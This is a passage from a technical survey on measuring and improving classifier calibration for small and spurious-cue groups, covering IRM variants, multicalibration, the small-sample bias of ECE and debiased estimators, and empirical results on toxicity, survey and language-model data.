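Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, measured calibration in the new environment for IRM and several variants. On Colored MNIST, ordinary training produced networks that were overconfident in the test environment. Strengthening the IRMv1 penalty improved calibration there, but among the methods they compared, those with higher test accuracy had lower training accuracy. On three datasets whose environments differ in rotation,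 artistic style or image source, the variance of ECE across environments averaged 31.1 for IRMv1, 13.4 for ordinary training and 9.4 for a variant of IRM that also compresses the features.

Yoshida and Naganuma used similar ECE values across environments as a sign of invariance, which can mislead. In the two-hospital example, the error at a score of 0.9 is 0.05 in both hospitals, although the score corresponds to a different outcome rate in each. They avoid the problem by assuming that models are overconfident in every environment.

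### Groups that depend on both input and label

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, connect this approach to multicalibration. Standard multicalibration defines groups by the input x. They allow a grouping function h(x, y) that also depends on the label, and require

E[h(X, Y)(Y − v) | f(X) = v] = 0, for every predicted value v and every h in the class.

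The most useful choice of h is a density ratio, which weights each case by how common it is in one environment relative to the pooled data. Weighting the pooled cases reproduces that environment's distribution, so scores that are calibrated under the weights are calibrated in that environment. Wu and colleagues prove that multicalibration for all these ratios is equivalent to invariance across the environments. They also prove an approximate version: if the squared calibration error is at most α for each ratio, no further adjustment of the scores can reduce the squared loss in any of the environments by more than 2√α.

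In the bird example, these functions can single out the conflicting group. If we pool equal numbers of images from the collections with 5% and 20% conflicting images, and the collections differ in nothing else, the pool has 12.5% conflicting images. The ratio h₁ for the first collection is 0.95/0.875 = 1.09 on agreeing images and 0.05/0.125 = 0.40 on conflicting ones. For the second collection, h₂ is 0.91 on agreeing images and 1.60 on conflicting ones. The combination 0.79h₂ − 0.67h₁ is 0 on agreeing images and 1 on conflicting ones. A classifier that is calibrated for both ratios is also calibrated for any weighted sum of them, so it must be calibrated on the conflicting group. The current classifier is not calibrated on that group, so it fails the test.

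Developers use the labels only in training, so the finished classifier needs only the image. Its predictions have to be equally reliable whether or not the background agrees. Unlike a multicalibrated classifier with groups defined by the input, it does not have to recognise conflicting images.

Wu and colleagues warn that a careless choice of h makes the requirement impossible to meet. If h(x, y) = y, multicalibration requires perfect prediction. For a label that is 0 or 1, calibration means that Y averages v among cases with prediction v. This choice of h adds the requirement that E[Y(Y − v) | f(X) = v] = 0. Since Y² = Y, the left side equals v − v², which is zero only if v is 0 or 1, so the classifier must be certain and always right. The same obstacle rules out calibration within a group of waterbirds alone. It doesn't arise for the conflicting group because that group contains both labels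 at each score.

Their algorithm, MC-PseudoLabel, begins with a trained model and a second classifier that estimates which environment a case came from, given its input and label. This second classifier supplies the grouping functions. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Sort the cases into narrow ranges of predicted value.
2. In each range, fit a linear regression that predicts the outcome from the grouping functions. If the regression improves on the model, the same score still means different things in different environments.
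3. Retrain the model to predict the regression's outputs, called pseudolabels, from the input alone.

If the regression can no longer improve on the model, the model is approximately multicalibrated. Wu and colleagues prove that the process converges to a predictor based on the stable features when the variables are jointly normal and the grouping functions are suitable. They don't prove this for general data. The retraining step can increase the loss on the pooled data, so the usual argument that each correction must lower the loss doesn't apply.

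The algorithm was tested only on regression tasks. For predicting income, with occupations as environments, its error in new environments was 0.428, compared with 0.487 for ordinary training and 0.455 for CLOvE. Training directly on data from the new environments gave an error of 0.332, so the algorithm closed less than half of the gap between ordinary training and that result. For estimating poverty from satellite images, the correlation between its predictions and outcomes was 0.50 in the worse of urban and rural areas, compared with 0.48 for ordinary training and 0.46 for CLOvE. Both of these differences in correlation are smaller than the variation between runs, which was at least 0.06.

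The poverty task also shows how much CLOvE depends on its penalty strength. Its correlation was 0.51 when the researchers chose the settings using data from the new countries, and 0.46 when they used only the training environments. MC-PseudoLabel, which has no penalty strength to choose, had correlations of 0.51 and 0.50 in the same two cases.

### Similar environments and overfitting

All these methods need environments in which the cue's strength varies. If both photo collections had 5% conflicting images, the classifier would be equally accurate on both, however much it relied on the background. With 5% and 10%, the difference would be only three percentage points. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves that when the training environments are very similar, the IRMv1 penalty can stay small for a model that uses spurious features. *Disentangling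 Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, deliberately varies the cue's strength to create suitable environments. Developers who collect data from existing hospitals or websites may not be able to do this.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that removal is easier when the cue is simple and its link to the label changes strongly, as with colour in Colored MNIST, than when the changes are subtle and involve many features. Even with colour, IRM helped only slightly in the paper's version of the test. After training on 500 images, accuracy on shifted data was 72% with IRM, 69% with ordinary training and 82% for a network given the digits in grey. With 2,000 images, the accuracies were 91%, 90% and 93%, respectively.

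Calibrating across environments is also difficult with large networks, which can classify every training image correctly with confidence near 1. Such a network has almost no calibration error in any training environment, whatever features it uses, so a penalty computed on those images would have nothing to correct. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove a related result in *Malign Overfitting* for linear classifiers with many more features than examples. In some settings with two environments, any learning method whose classifier separates all the training data by a margin will, with 99% probability, have an error of at least one half in some possible environment. Some classifiers in these settings do fit the data and ignore the cue, but the training data are not enough to identify them.

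Their remedy is to train a classifier for each environment and then combine the classifiers' outputs under an invariance requirement, using held-out data for the second stage. On Waterbirds, they penalized the difference in false-negative rates between backgrounds. In ordinary training, the penalty stopped working once the model had about 1,000 features and fitted all its training data. In a two-stage version that reused the training data, the penalty reduced the difference by about 20% on average, regardless of model size. These experiments did not measure calibration, but the result supports applying a calibration penalty to held-out data, as the WILDS experiments did.

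### The cost of dropping a useful cue

A classifier that ignores the cue loses accuracy wherever the cue still works. In the usual Colored MNIST training environments, using only shape instead of colour reduces the best possible accuracy from 85% to 75%. That loss is worthwhile if colour's link to the label may reverse, but not if the link is certain to last. When the training environments are few or unlike the test data, an invariance penalty can also suppress stable features that would have helped, which *DivIL* (2025) calls "over-invariance".

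Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, examine a case in which an unstable feature partly replaces a missing one. The outcome is Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, but the model cannot observe C₁. It can observe X = C₁ − C₂ + noise, which does not cause Y but carries information about C₁. All the causes and noise terms are independent with variance 1. The best prediction from C₂ alone has a squared error of 2, while adding X lowers it to 1.5. If someone later adds noise with variance δ² to X, the error of the model that uses X rises to 1.5 + δ²/4, which is worse than using C₂ alone once δ² exceeds 2.

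The missing cause can also leave an invariance method with no invariant set of features to use. If the average of C₁ differs between environments, so does the relation between Y and any combination of the observed features C₂ and X, even though C₂ causes Y in the same way everywhere. This happened in a study of bicycle hire, so the invariance-based method predicted a constant.

Zuo and Wang propose choosing the features separately for each new environment. In their example, added noise raises the variance of X relative to that of C₂, which developers can detect without labels. Their method learns from the training environments which such changes make a feature unreliable, then keeps or drops the feature accordingly. It predicted better than fixed sets of features in simulations and two applications, although the gains on census income data were small. They also prove that no summary of the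 unlabelled inputs can determine which features to use when two shifts look the same in those inputs but require different features.

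## How reliably can calibration be measured in a small group?

All four positions depend on measuring calibration within groups, and the conflicting group is usually among the smallest. Binned ECE, the standard measure, overestimates calibration error on average when there are few cases. A small group can therefore look worse calibrated than a large one even if the classifier is equally well calibrated on both. Many published gaps for conflicting groups may be overstated for this reason.

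### Why binned ECE is too high in small samples

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated and has a confidence close to 0.8 on each of 100 test cases. We sort the cases by confidence into 15 bins of six or seven cases each. In a bin of seven, accuracy can be 5/7 (0.71) or 6/7 (0.86), but it cannot be 0.8, and the same problem occurs in a bin of six. Every bin therefore shows an error. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) trace the bias in ECE to the absolute value in its formula, which makes all these chance errors positive, so a bin with too many correct predictions cannot offset one with too few.

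The size of the bias follows from the spread of accuracy within a bin. If n cases fill B bins equally, each bin has n/B cases. If each prediction is right with probability p, the accuracy in a bin varies around p with standard deviation

σ = √(p(1 − p)) × √(B/n).

When a roughly normal error has mean zero and standard deviation σ, its absolute value averages √(2/π) × σ, or about 0.8σ. ECE is the average of these absolute errors over the bins, so for a perfectly calibrated classifier

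expected ECE ≈ √(2/π) × √(p(1 − p)) × √(B/n).

The table gives this value for p = 0.8. The true calibration error is zero in every cell.

| Cases | 15 bins | 5 bins | 1 bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.124 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| 500 | 0.055 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| 2,000 | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

With 15 bins, a group of 100 cases would appear to have ten times the calibration error of a group of 10,000. Halving this bias takes four times as many cases or a quarter as many bins. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves a similar result for squared errors, where the bias becomes negligible only if there are few bins relative to the number of cases.

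With fewer bins, binned ECE can be too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a wide bin. Kumar and colleagues measured a recalibrated network on 25,000 images from ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. With 15 bins, its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high. Noise can also make binned ECE too high, and in a small group there may be no number of bins that avoids both problems.

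The bias also depends on how well calibrated the classifier really is. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call the effect "folding", because taking the absolute value folds the negative part of the distribution over onto the positive part. If the true error at some confidence level is e and its estimate has standard error σ, the absolute value of the estimate averages

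σ√(2/π) exp(−e²/(2σ²)) + e[2Φ(e/σ) − 1],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At e = 0 this is the 0.8σ from above. As e grows relative to σ, it approaches e and the bias disappears. In their illustration, a true error of 0.010 appears as 0.025 on average, whereas a true error of 0.045 appears as 0.047.

They also showed the effect on data from a trial of heart attack treatments. They used 8,830 patients to fit a model that predicts death within 30 days, then measured its calibration on random samples from 32,000 others. They used the integrated calibration index, which works like ECE but compares predictions with a smooth curve instead of bins. Over 100 repetitions, the average index was 0.0130 in samples of 500 patients and 0.0044 in the full 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have averaged 0.0120 with 500 patients, so an analyst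 with a sample of that size could have reported substantial miscalibration that was almost entirely noise. A second model, fitted to 500 patients, was poorly calibrated, and its index changed much less, from 0.0194 in samples of 500 to 0.0159 in the full 32,000.

### Why resampling the same data does not remove the bias

Researchers often report ECE with a bootstrap interval. They resample the test set with replacement many times, keeping its size the same, and compute ECE on each sample. The spread of the results indicates how much ECE varies by chance, but not how biased it is.

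The resampled values are more biased than the original. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the accuracy in a bin differs from p by chance, with variance σ². Resampling adds more chance variation, with about the same variance but centred on the test-set accuracy rather than p. The total variance is therefore about 2σ², and the resampled ECE averages about √2 times the original. With 100 cases and 15 bins, the average ECE is 0.17 after resampling and 0.12 before, while the true value is zero.

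Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that the bootstrap interval can't include zero even for a perfectly calibrated model, because an average of absolute errors is always positive. A reader who takes an interval above zero as evidence of miscalibration will therefore conclude that every group is miscalibrated.

### Skin lesions and unequal group sizes

The bias can make a model look unfair. Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis*, trained a network to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions in a Brazilian collection of 2,298 clinical photographs. Skin tone was recorded for 1,494 of them, with about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned cases. The researchers repeated the training and testing on 25 different splits of the data.

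The network separated malignant from benign lesions about equally well in both groups, but ECE and related measures tended to be worse for dark-skinned patients, and some of the differences were statistically significant. The differences vanished when the comparison used random subsets of the light-skinned test cases, each as large as the dark-skinned group.

Matching the sizes could remove a difference because it makes the bias similar in both groups, or because it discards data, which makes a real difference harder to detect. Comparing the full set of light-skinned test cases with a random subset of them helps to separate these explanations. Most of the calibration measures differed significantly between the two sets, and skin tone cannot explain that difference.

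Ricci Lara and colleagues also ran a check on one million synthetic cases with known true probabilities. They adjusted the scores to create a perfectly calibrated model, a slightly miscalibrated one and a severely miscalibrated one, then computed ECE on samples of 10% to 100% of the test cases. For the perfectly calibrated model, ECE was clearly higher on the smaller samples. The effect weakened as miscalibration increased, consistent with the folding formula. Developers usually recalibrate a model before releasing it. Ricci Lara and colleagues warn that this makes comparisons between groups of different sizes more misleading, because the remaining errors are small compared with the noise.

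The study shows that the original comparison was unreliable, but not that the network was equally well calibrated for both groups. A ratio of 20 to 1 implies a total of about 70 cases with dark skin, or about 14 in each test set if a test set held a fifth of the images. With 70 cases and an accuracy of 0.8, the 95% margin of error on accuracy alone is ±0.09. The study could therefore have missed a calibration gap of several percentage points in either direction.

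### Matching sizes and simulating a calibrated classifier

Size matching is easy to apply to any measure, but it reduces the large group's precision to that of the small one and leaves both values too high. It makes the bias equal only if the classifier has similar confidence in both groups. The factor √(p(1 − p)) is 0.40 at a confidence of 0.8 and 0.22 at 0.95, so if two perfectly calibrated groups had equal sizes and equally filled bins, the one at 0.8 would still appear to have nearly twice the error of the one at 0.95.

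A simulated null avoids this problem because it uses the group's own confidence scores. The simulation marks each case correct with probability equal to its confidence, and wrong otherwise, then calculates ECE from the results. Repeating this thousands of times shows the range of ECE values that a perfectly calibrated classifier would produce on the same cases. If the observed ECE is above 95% of the simulated values, chance is an unlikely explanation.

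Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulations to measure how much miscalibration a statistical test can detect. They spread confidence evenly from 0 to 1, varied the true calibration error, and allowed a false alarm rate of 5%. With fewer than 500 cases, the test reliably detected only errors above 10%. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases. Failing to find miscalibration in a small group is therefore weak evidence that the model is well calibrated on that group.

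The simulated null also doesn't measure the size of the error. Subtracting its average from the observed ECE would correct too much in a badly calibrated group, where folding adds little.

### Debiased estimators

It is easier to correct the bias for squared errors than for absolute ones. In a bin with n_s cases, an observed accuracy ŷ_s and a confidence s, chance adds the variance of ŷ_s to the squared difference (s − ŷ_s)². An estimator from meteorology therefore subtracts an estimate of this variance:

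squared calibration error ≈ Σₛ (n_s/n) × [(s − ŷ_s)² − ŷ_s(1 − ŷ_s)/(n_s − 1)].

Without the subtraction, each bin adds a bias of order 1/n, so B bins add a bias of order B/n. Kumar and colleagues prove that to estimate the squared calibration error to within half its value, the uncorrected estimator needs a number of cases that grows in proportion to B, while the corrected one needs a number that grows in proportion to √B. Their guarantee applies to models that give a limited number of distinct probabilities, each reasonably often. A small group may not meet that condition, and its corrected estimate can be negative.

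One bootstrap correction for ECE simulates new bin accuracies around the observed ones and subtracts the resulting increase in ECE. It was proposed as a heuristic, without a guarantee, and it leaves some bias. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with 100 cases and 15 bins, the average measured ECE is 0.12, and simulation raises it to 0.17. Subtracting the increase of 0.05 leaves 0.07, although the true ECE is 0.

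To remove more of the bias, Sadatsafavi and colleagues multiply the whole curve of observed errors by one factor between 0 and 1. They choose the factor so that errors of the reduced size would, after folding, produce the observed average. If the observed average is no higher than noise alone would produce, the factor is zero. In simulations with perfectly calibrated models, this method removed 52% to 66% of the bias, depending on how they drew the calibration curve. A version of the subtraction method removed 34% to 43%.

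For miscalibrated models, working backwards also reduced the average bias, but the estimates' typical distance from the truth changed little (from a 7% decrease to a 10% increase). A researcher with one small group has only one estimate, so a correction that makes estimates right on average may not make that estimate much more accurate.

Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data. They start with two equally filled bins and add more until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next. They tested the method on simulated data modelled on ten trained image classifiers. It had less bias than the debiased estimator when the simulations copied the classifiers' actual miscalibration, but more when the simulated model was perfectly calibrated. The better choice therefore depends partly on how miscalibrated the model is, which is what researchers want to measure.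 They also used each measure to choose among three recalibration methods for the ten classifiers. Using standard binned ECE led to the best method for three classifiers, and using their measure led to it for seven.

Their method assumes that accuracy rises with confidence. This is reasonable for a whole population, but it may fail in a conflicting group. If a more prominent background makes the classifier more confident of the wrong bird, accuracy in that group can fall as confidence rises.

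*V-ECE* (2026) describes another way to avoid folding, which requires knowing only whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level. One set of data provides these directions. The ECE estimate is then the average signed error in a second set, counted as positive where it agrees with the predicted direction and negative where it does not, so chance errors in that set can cancel. A wrong direction makes the estimate too low in proportion to the true error at that level, so it matters least where the classifier is nearly calibrated. The drawback is that a group with 100 cases has to provide data for both steps.

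Ricci Lara and colleagues suggest a different measure when there are few cases. They fit one Platt scaling curve to validation data from all patients, then calculate how much the curve lowers the average loss on each group's test cases. This "calibration loss" changed little with sample size in their experiments, but it measures only errors that the shared curve can correct. In the evenly split bird example, Platt scaling fitted to all the images leaves the classifier unchanged, so the calibration loss would be zero in every group, including the conflicting one.

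### Smoothed and cumulative measures

Smoothed ECE, which Hansen and colleagues used for their worst-group comparisons, averages over nearby predictions instead of bins. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) uses a bandwidth σ to set how far this averaging reaches. The calibration error never rises as σ increases, so exactly one value of σ equals the error it produces, and the paper reports that value. Small changes in the predictions therefore cause only small changes in the result, whereas with bins a small change can move a case across a boundary and make the result jump.

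For a perfectly calibrated classifier, smoothed ECE is zero over the whole population but positive in a finite sample. If predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the definition implies a value of about 0.065 with 100 cases and 0.014 with 10,000, compared with 0.12 and 0.012 for ECE with 15 bins. Smoothing thus roughly halves the bias in the smaller sample. On the same assumption, a perfectly calibrated model would average a smoothed ECE of about 0.10 in a group of 25 people, about half the worst-group error of 0.204 that Hansen and colleagues found with the list that included a group of this size.

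Cumulative measures need neither bins nor a bandwidth. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, sort the cases by predicted probability and add up the errors y − f from the lowest prediction to the highest. They then find the stretch of predictions over which the total error is largest in absolute value, and divide that total by the number of cases. The result is the Kuiper metric. Under perfect calibration the running total is a random walk, so chance errors partly cancel before anyone takes an absolute value. The metric then averages at most about 1.6 times

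σ_k = √(Σ f(1 − f)) / n_k,

where n_k is the number of cases in group k. With 100 cases and predictions near 0.8, this is about 0.064.

That is still too much noise to find the worst of many groups, so Guy and colleagues divide each group's metric by its own σ_k before taking the maximum, then multiply by the σ of the whole population to return to the original scale. They tested this on a survey of 134,094 Californian households, using a model that predicts whether a household owns a tablet computer. Isotonic regression reduced the scaled maximum from 0.057 to 0.017. The unscaled maximum rose from 0.41 to 0.53, but it mostly measured noise in the smallest groups. In groups as small as the ones that produced these maxima, a perfectly calibrated model would have averaged about 0.2.

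Scaling by noise makes large errors in small groups look smaller. Suppose the conflicting group has 50 of 1,000 images and a gap of 0.57, and confidence is the same on every image. Its scaled value is about 0.57 × √(50/1,000), or 0.13. The gap is still about 16 times σ_k, so it would be easy to detect if the rest of the population were well calibrated. But a moderate error in the whole population could exceed 0.13, and the metric would reflect that error instead. Guy and colleagues accept this because they expect developers to correct errors in the whole population first. Someone mainly concerned about harm to a small group may have the opposite priority.

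### The plain gap between confidence and accuracy

The simplest measure is a group's average confidence minus its accuracy. It keeps its sign, so chance errors cancel and the estimate is right on average for a group of any size. If we treat the average confidence as fixed, the 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of cases in the group. Near 50% accuracy, a margin of ±0.05 requires 1.96² × 0.25/0.05², or about 384 cases. If the group makes up 2.5% of the data, as waterbirds on land do in the evenly split example, a random sample needs about 15,400 cases to include that many. At 80% accuracy, 246 group members are enough, or about 9,800 cases in all.

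Detecting a large gap takes far less data. With 50 conflicting images and an accuracy of 0.36, the margin is ±0.13, so a measured gap of 0.57 has an interval from 0.44 to 0.70, well above zero. But 50 images are too few to show whether a new method has reduced a gap from 0.10 to 0.05.

The plain gap is an average, so it misses errors that cancel within the group. This matters less if a spurious cue makes the classifier overconfident at nearly every confidence level in the conflicting group.

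Reporting only the largest absolute gap across groups can make calibration look worse than it is, because random errors in either direction count as positive gaps. If four groups each had 384 cases, accuracy near 50% and a true gap of zero, the largest absolute gap would still average about 0.037. Reporting all four signed gaps with their margins of error avoids this.

### How many cases it takes to learn a multicalibrated predictor

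Small groups also limit how well a method can correct predictions. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina et al., 2026) determines how many cases a method needs to learn a predictor with multicalibration error of at most ε. The paper defines this error as the largest weighted ECE of any group, where the weight is the group's share of the population. If the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, the method needs about ε⁻³ cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while average calibration needs only about ε⁻². For ε = 0.01, these expressions equal 1,000,000 and 10,000.

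Average calibration requires less data than multicalibration because a constant prediction can achieve it, and estimating the average outcome takes only about ε⁻² cases. Multicalibration can force a predictor to be accurate for many kinds of input. The proof uses an example with about m kinds, where m is close to 1/ε. The probability of the outcome rises by about 1/m from each kind to the next, with small shifts that the method has to discover. The number of groups grows only as a power of log(1/ε), but they are enough to ensure that any predictor with low multicalibration error is close to the true probability for most kinds. Detecting a shift of size 1/m takes about m² cases of one kind, so m kinds require about m³ cases.

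A known type of algorithm reaches this rate by choosing its predictions partly at random. The guarantee for the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues requires about ε⁻⁷ cases by the same measure of error. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, show that more cases are needed when a model predicts several linked quantities. Calibrating the mean, variance and skewness of an outcome together takes about ε⁻⁵ cases.

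The ε⁻³ result doesn't apply to a benchmark with a fixed list of four groups. Four overlapping groups divide the population into at most 2⁴ = 16 cells, according to which groups each case belongs to. A method can predict the estimated average outcome in each cell, using about 16ε⁻² cases. As ε shrinks, this requirement grows at the same rate as for average calibration. Waterbirds has only four cells because its four label-cue groups don't overlap. The theorem assumes that groups depend only on the input, so it covers the two backgrounds but not the four label-cue groups.

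The size of the smallest group therefore sets the practical limit for such a benchmark. Because Collina and colleagues weight errors by group size, a guarantee of ε = 0.05 allows any calibration gap in a group with 2.5% of the cases, and limiting that group's gap to 0.05 would require ε = 0.00125. Counting the cases in the group is more informative. If researchers held out all 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set for measurement, the margin of error would be ±0.13 near 50% accuracy, and none would be left for training.

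## How large are the gaps in practice, and do robust training and deferral close them?

Few studies measure calibration on conflicting groups. More studies compare attribute groups, such as comments that mention different identities.

### Toxic comments that mention an identity

Surana made the most detailed comparison, training DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments and testing it on 20,000 others. About 8% of the comments were toxic. Surana compared test comments that mention a given identity with a background group of 18,217 that mention none. After ordinary training, ECE was 0.013 overall and 0.010 on the background, but ranged from 0.039 to 0.144 across the identity groups. The 95% interval for the difference from the background was above zero for every identity group, and Surana concluded that the classifier was significantly miscalibrated on all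 of them.

That conclusion is too strong because the identity groups had only 83 to 566 comments. Binned ECE is biased upwards in samples that small, so an interval above zero does not by itself show miscalibration.

The third column of the table gives a rough upper limit for the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same error rate. This limit assumes that predictions are sorted into 15 bins by confidence. With two classes, confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, so only eight of the bins can contain predictions. The last two columns show ECE after two kinds of group-robust training.

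| Group | Comments | Upper limit from chance | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, reweighting | ECE, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 18,217 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Female | 566 | 0.026 | 0.039 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| Male | 506 | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.110 | 0.128 |
| Christian | 474 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.074 | 0.110 |
| White | 276 | 0.058 | 0.087 | 0.257 | 0.135 |
| Muslim | 247 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
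| Black | 146 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.255 | 0.145 |
| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 0.081 | 0.096 | 0.178 | 0.114 |
| Jewish | 83 | 0.091 | 0.144 | 0.185 | 0.129 |

After ordinary training, noise could account for at most 63% to 85% of the measured ECE in the identity groups. Its true share is probably smaller, because comments do not fill the bins equally. But if Surana sorted comments by their probability of being toxic, all 15 bins are available and these limits are 37% higher.

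The bootstrap intervals also suggest a lot of noise. Resampling a test set raises ECE by about 41% if the measured ECE is all noise, and hardly at all if the calibration errors are large and real. The midpoints of Surana's intervals imply increases of 11% to 46% across the eight identity groups, with seven at about 25% or more. For comments about women, the estimated difference from the background was 0.029, near the bottom of its interval of 0.026 to 0.060. The eight differences are also not independent evidence, because the groups overlap. Their sizes add up to 2,427, but only 1,783 test comments mention an identity.

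The error rates are more reliable because they don't depend on bins. The classifier's error rate on comments that mention white people was 19.9 percentage points higher than on the background, about 25% compared with 5%. With 276 comments, the margin of error is about 5 points. A high error rate does not prove overconfidence, since the classifier could also be less confident on these comments. Average confidence minus accuracy would test for overconfidence more directly.

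### Gaps in survey data and language models

In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) used boosted decision trees to predict how 4,591 Americans would rate the expected impact of AI on a five-point scale. Across 12 groups defined by race and education, average confidence stayed between 0.56 and 0.58, while accuracy ranged from 0.44 to 0.55. Overconfidence, the difference between the two, ranged from 0.017 to 0.116 and was highest for Hispanic college graduates.

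These values are averages over 100 random splits of the data, but the splits reuse the same people. With only 209 Hispanic college graduates, the margin of error on their accuracy is still about ±0.07. A chi-squared test for differences among the 12 gaps gives about 10 with 11 degrees of freedom, which is what chance would produce. The data are therefore consistent with the model being overconfident by about 0.05 in every group, which a single temperature could largely correct.

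Noise also complicates Rafe and Das's main result, which concerns prediction sets. They found that per-group thresholds increased the difference in coverage between the best- and worst-covered groups from 0.135 to 0.147. They calculated this difference within each split and then averaged it, so it includes the chance variation of small groups. Averaging each group's coverage over the splits first gives a difference of 0.056 with a shared threshold and 0.038 with per-group thresholds. The per-group thresholds brought the groups' average coverage closer together but made the results of individual splits less stable. Some of these thresholds were based on as few as 32 people.

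Language models show much larger calibration errors on conflicting cases. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) tested multiple-choice questions in which a popular option was wrong. On one set of such questions, Gemma-2-9b, an open model from 2024, had an ECE of 0.447. Chance alone would produce an average ECE of at most about 0.15 with 100 questions and 15 bins. A correction for popularity reduced the ECE to 0.178. Across eight models, the same correction raised accuracy on such questions by an average of 27.6 percentage points, so some of the calibration improvement probably came from better answers.

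*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested language models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect reliance on grammatical shortcuts. One shortcut is assuming that a sentence implies every clause it contains. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply that the artist slept. Two models with fewer than a billion parameters were right on only 16% to 21% of the pairs where this shortcut fails, and their calibration error over all 300 test pairs was about 0.18. HANS has two labels, so if the models chose between only those, their confidence was at least 0.5, which means they were overconfident by at least 0.29 on the pairs where the shortcut fails.

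Every model with three billion parameters or more avoided the failure, with accuracy of 0.89 to 0.94 and calibration error of 0.025 to 0.087. This supports the view that a better model can remove a group's calibration error without a special remedy. But size does not protect against every shortcut. Gemma-2-9b, which has nine billion parameters, still failed badly when popularity was the cue.

### What group-robust training does to confidence

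Surana also trained a classifier with reweighting, which weights each comment in inverse proportion to the number of comments with the same identity and label. This increased ECE in all eight identity groups, and the largest ECE gap between an identity group and the background rose to 0.232. These increases are mostly real, because resampling raises the identity groups' ECE by only about 3% or less. Reweighting did improve the ranking of comments. The chance that a toxic background comment scored higher than a harmless comment about white people rose from 0.78 to 0.88.

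Group DRO nearly removed the differences in calibration between groups, but only because it made calibration on the background as poor as in the identity groups. Error rates also remained unequal. The error rate on comments about white people was 20.5 percentage points above the background's, compared with 19.9 after ordinary training.

Surana gives Group DRO's overall ECE as 0.134, which is hard to reconcile with the group figures. With the same bins, the ECE of a whole population cannot exceed the size-weighted average of its groups' ECEs. The background makes up 91% of the test set and has an ECE of 0.118, so the overall value should be about 0.12 or less. The figures may come from different runs or different binning.

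Both methods also produced more high-confidence errors, a finding that does not depend on ECE. The share of harmless comments about white people that received a toxicity probability above 0.9 was 0.5% after ordinary training, 10.4% after reweighting and 9.3% after Group DRO. These percentages correspond to about 1, 19 and 17 comments, so the increase is clear but its exact size is not. A website that automatically removes comments scoring above 0.9 would remove more of these harmless comments after either kind of robust training.

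Extra weight on rare cases can distort probabilities even without any memorisation. Suppose a comment has a true probability p of being toxic and training gives toxic comments w times the weight of harmless ones. The predicted probability q that minimises the weighted loss −wp log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) is

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

If 8% of comments are toxic and the weights give both labels equal influence, the weight w on toxic comments is 0.92/0.08 = 11.5. A comment with a true toxicity probability of 0.08 then gets a prediction of 0.5. Surana's Group DRO results show a shift in the same direction, with the average predicted toxicity of harmless comments about white people rising from 0.214 to 0.253. The reweighted classifier's average for the same comments instead fell to 0.129, though a few received extreme scores.

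### A fitted temperature of 1.0 with an ECE of 0.134

Surana's best temperature was 1.0 for all three classifiers. This is expected after ordinary training, where overall ECE was low, but surprising after Group DRO, because a classifier that is overconfident at every confidence level, or underconfident at every level, needs a temperature other than 1.0.

A temperature of 1 is possible if errors in the two directions balance. With two classes, let dᵢ be the difference between the two logits for comment i, let pᵢ be the classifier's confidence, and let cᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The best temperature is 1 when

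Σᵢ dᵢ(cᵢ − pᵢ) = 0.

For example, suppose a classifier labels 90% of comments "not toxic" with a confidence of 0.875 and is right on 97.8% of them. It labels the other 10% "toxic" with a confidence of 0.99 and is right on 60%. This makes 8% of all comments toxic, as in Surana's data. The best temperature is 1, even though the ECE is 0.13, because the underconfidence on the first set balances the overconfidence on the second, whose logits are further apart.

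Group DRO's errors would then run in opposite directions at different confidence levels, whereas Surana describes them as uniform. A fault in the temperature search is also possible, since three quite different classifiers had exactly the same result. Surana searched values from 0.5 to 5.0 but does not state the step size. Computing the loss at a few other temperatures would show which explanation is right.

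### Group-robust training on other datasets

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets. They reported ECE only for the whole test set, so their results show how robust training affects average calibration but not whether it closes gaps between groups. The table covers the four of these datasets that are most common in research on spurious cues, and gives results for the setting where group labels are available in training. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs, and its spurious cue is the presence of a negation word.

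| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary | Worst-group accuracy, Group DRO | ECE, ordinary | ECE, reweighting | ECE, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
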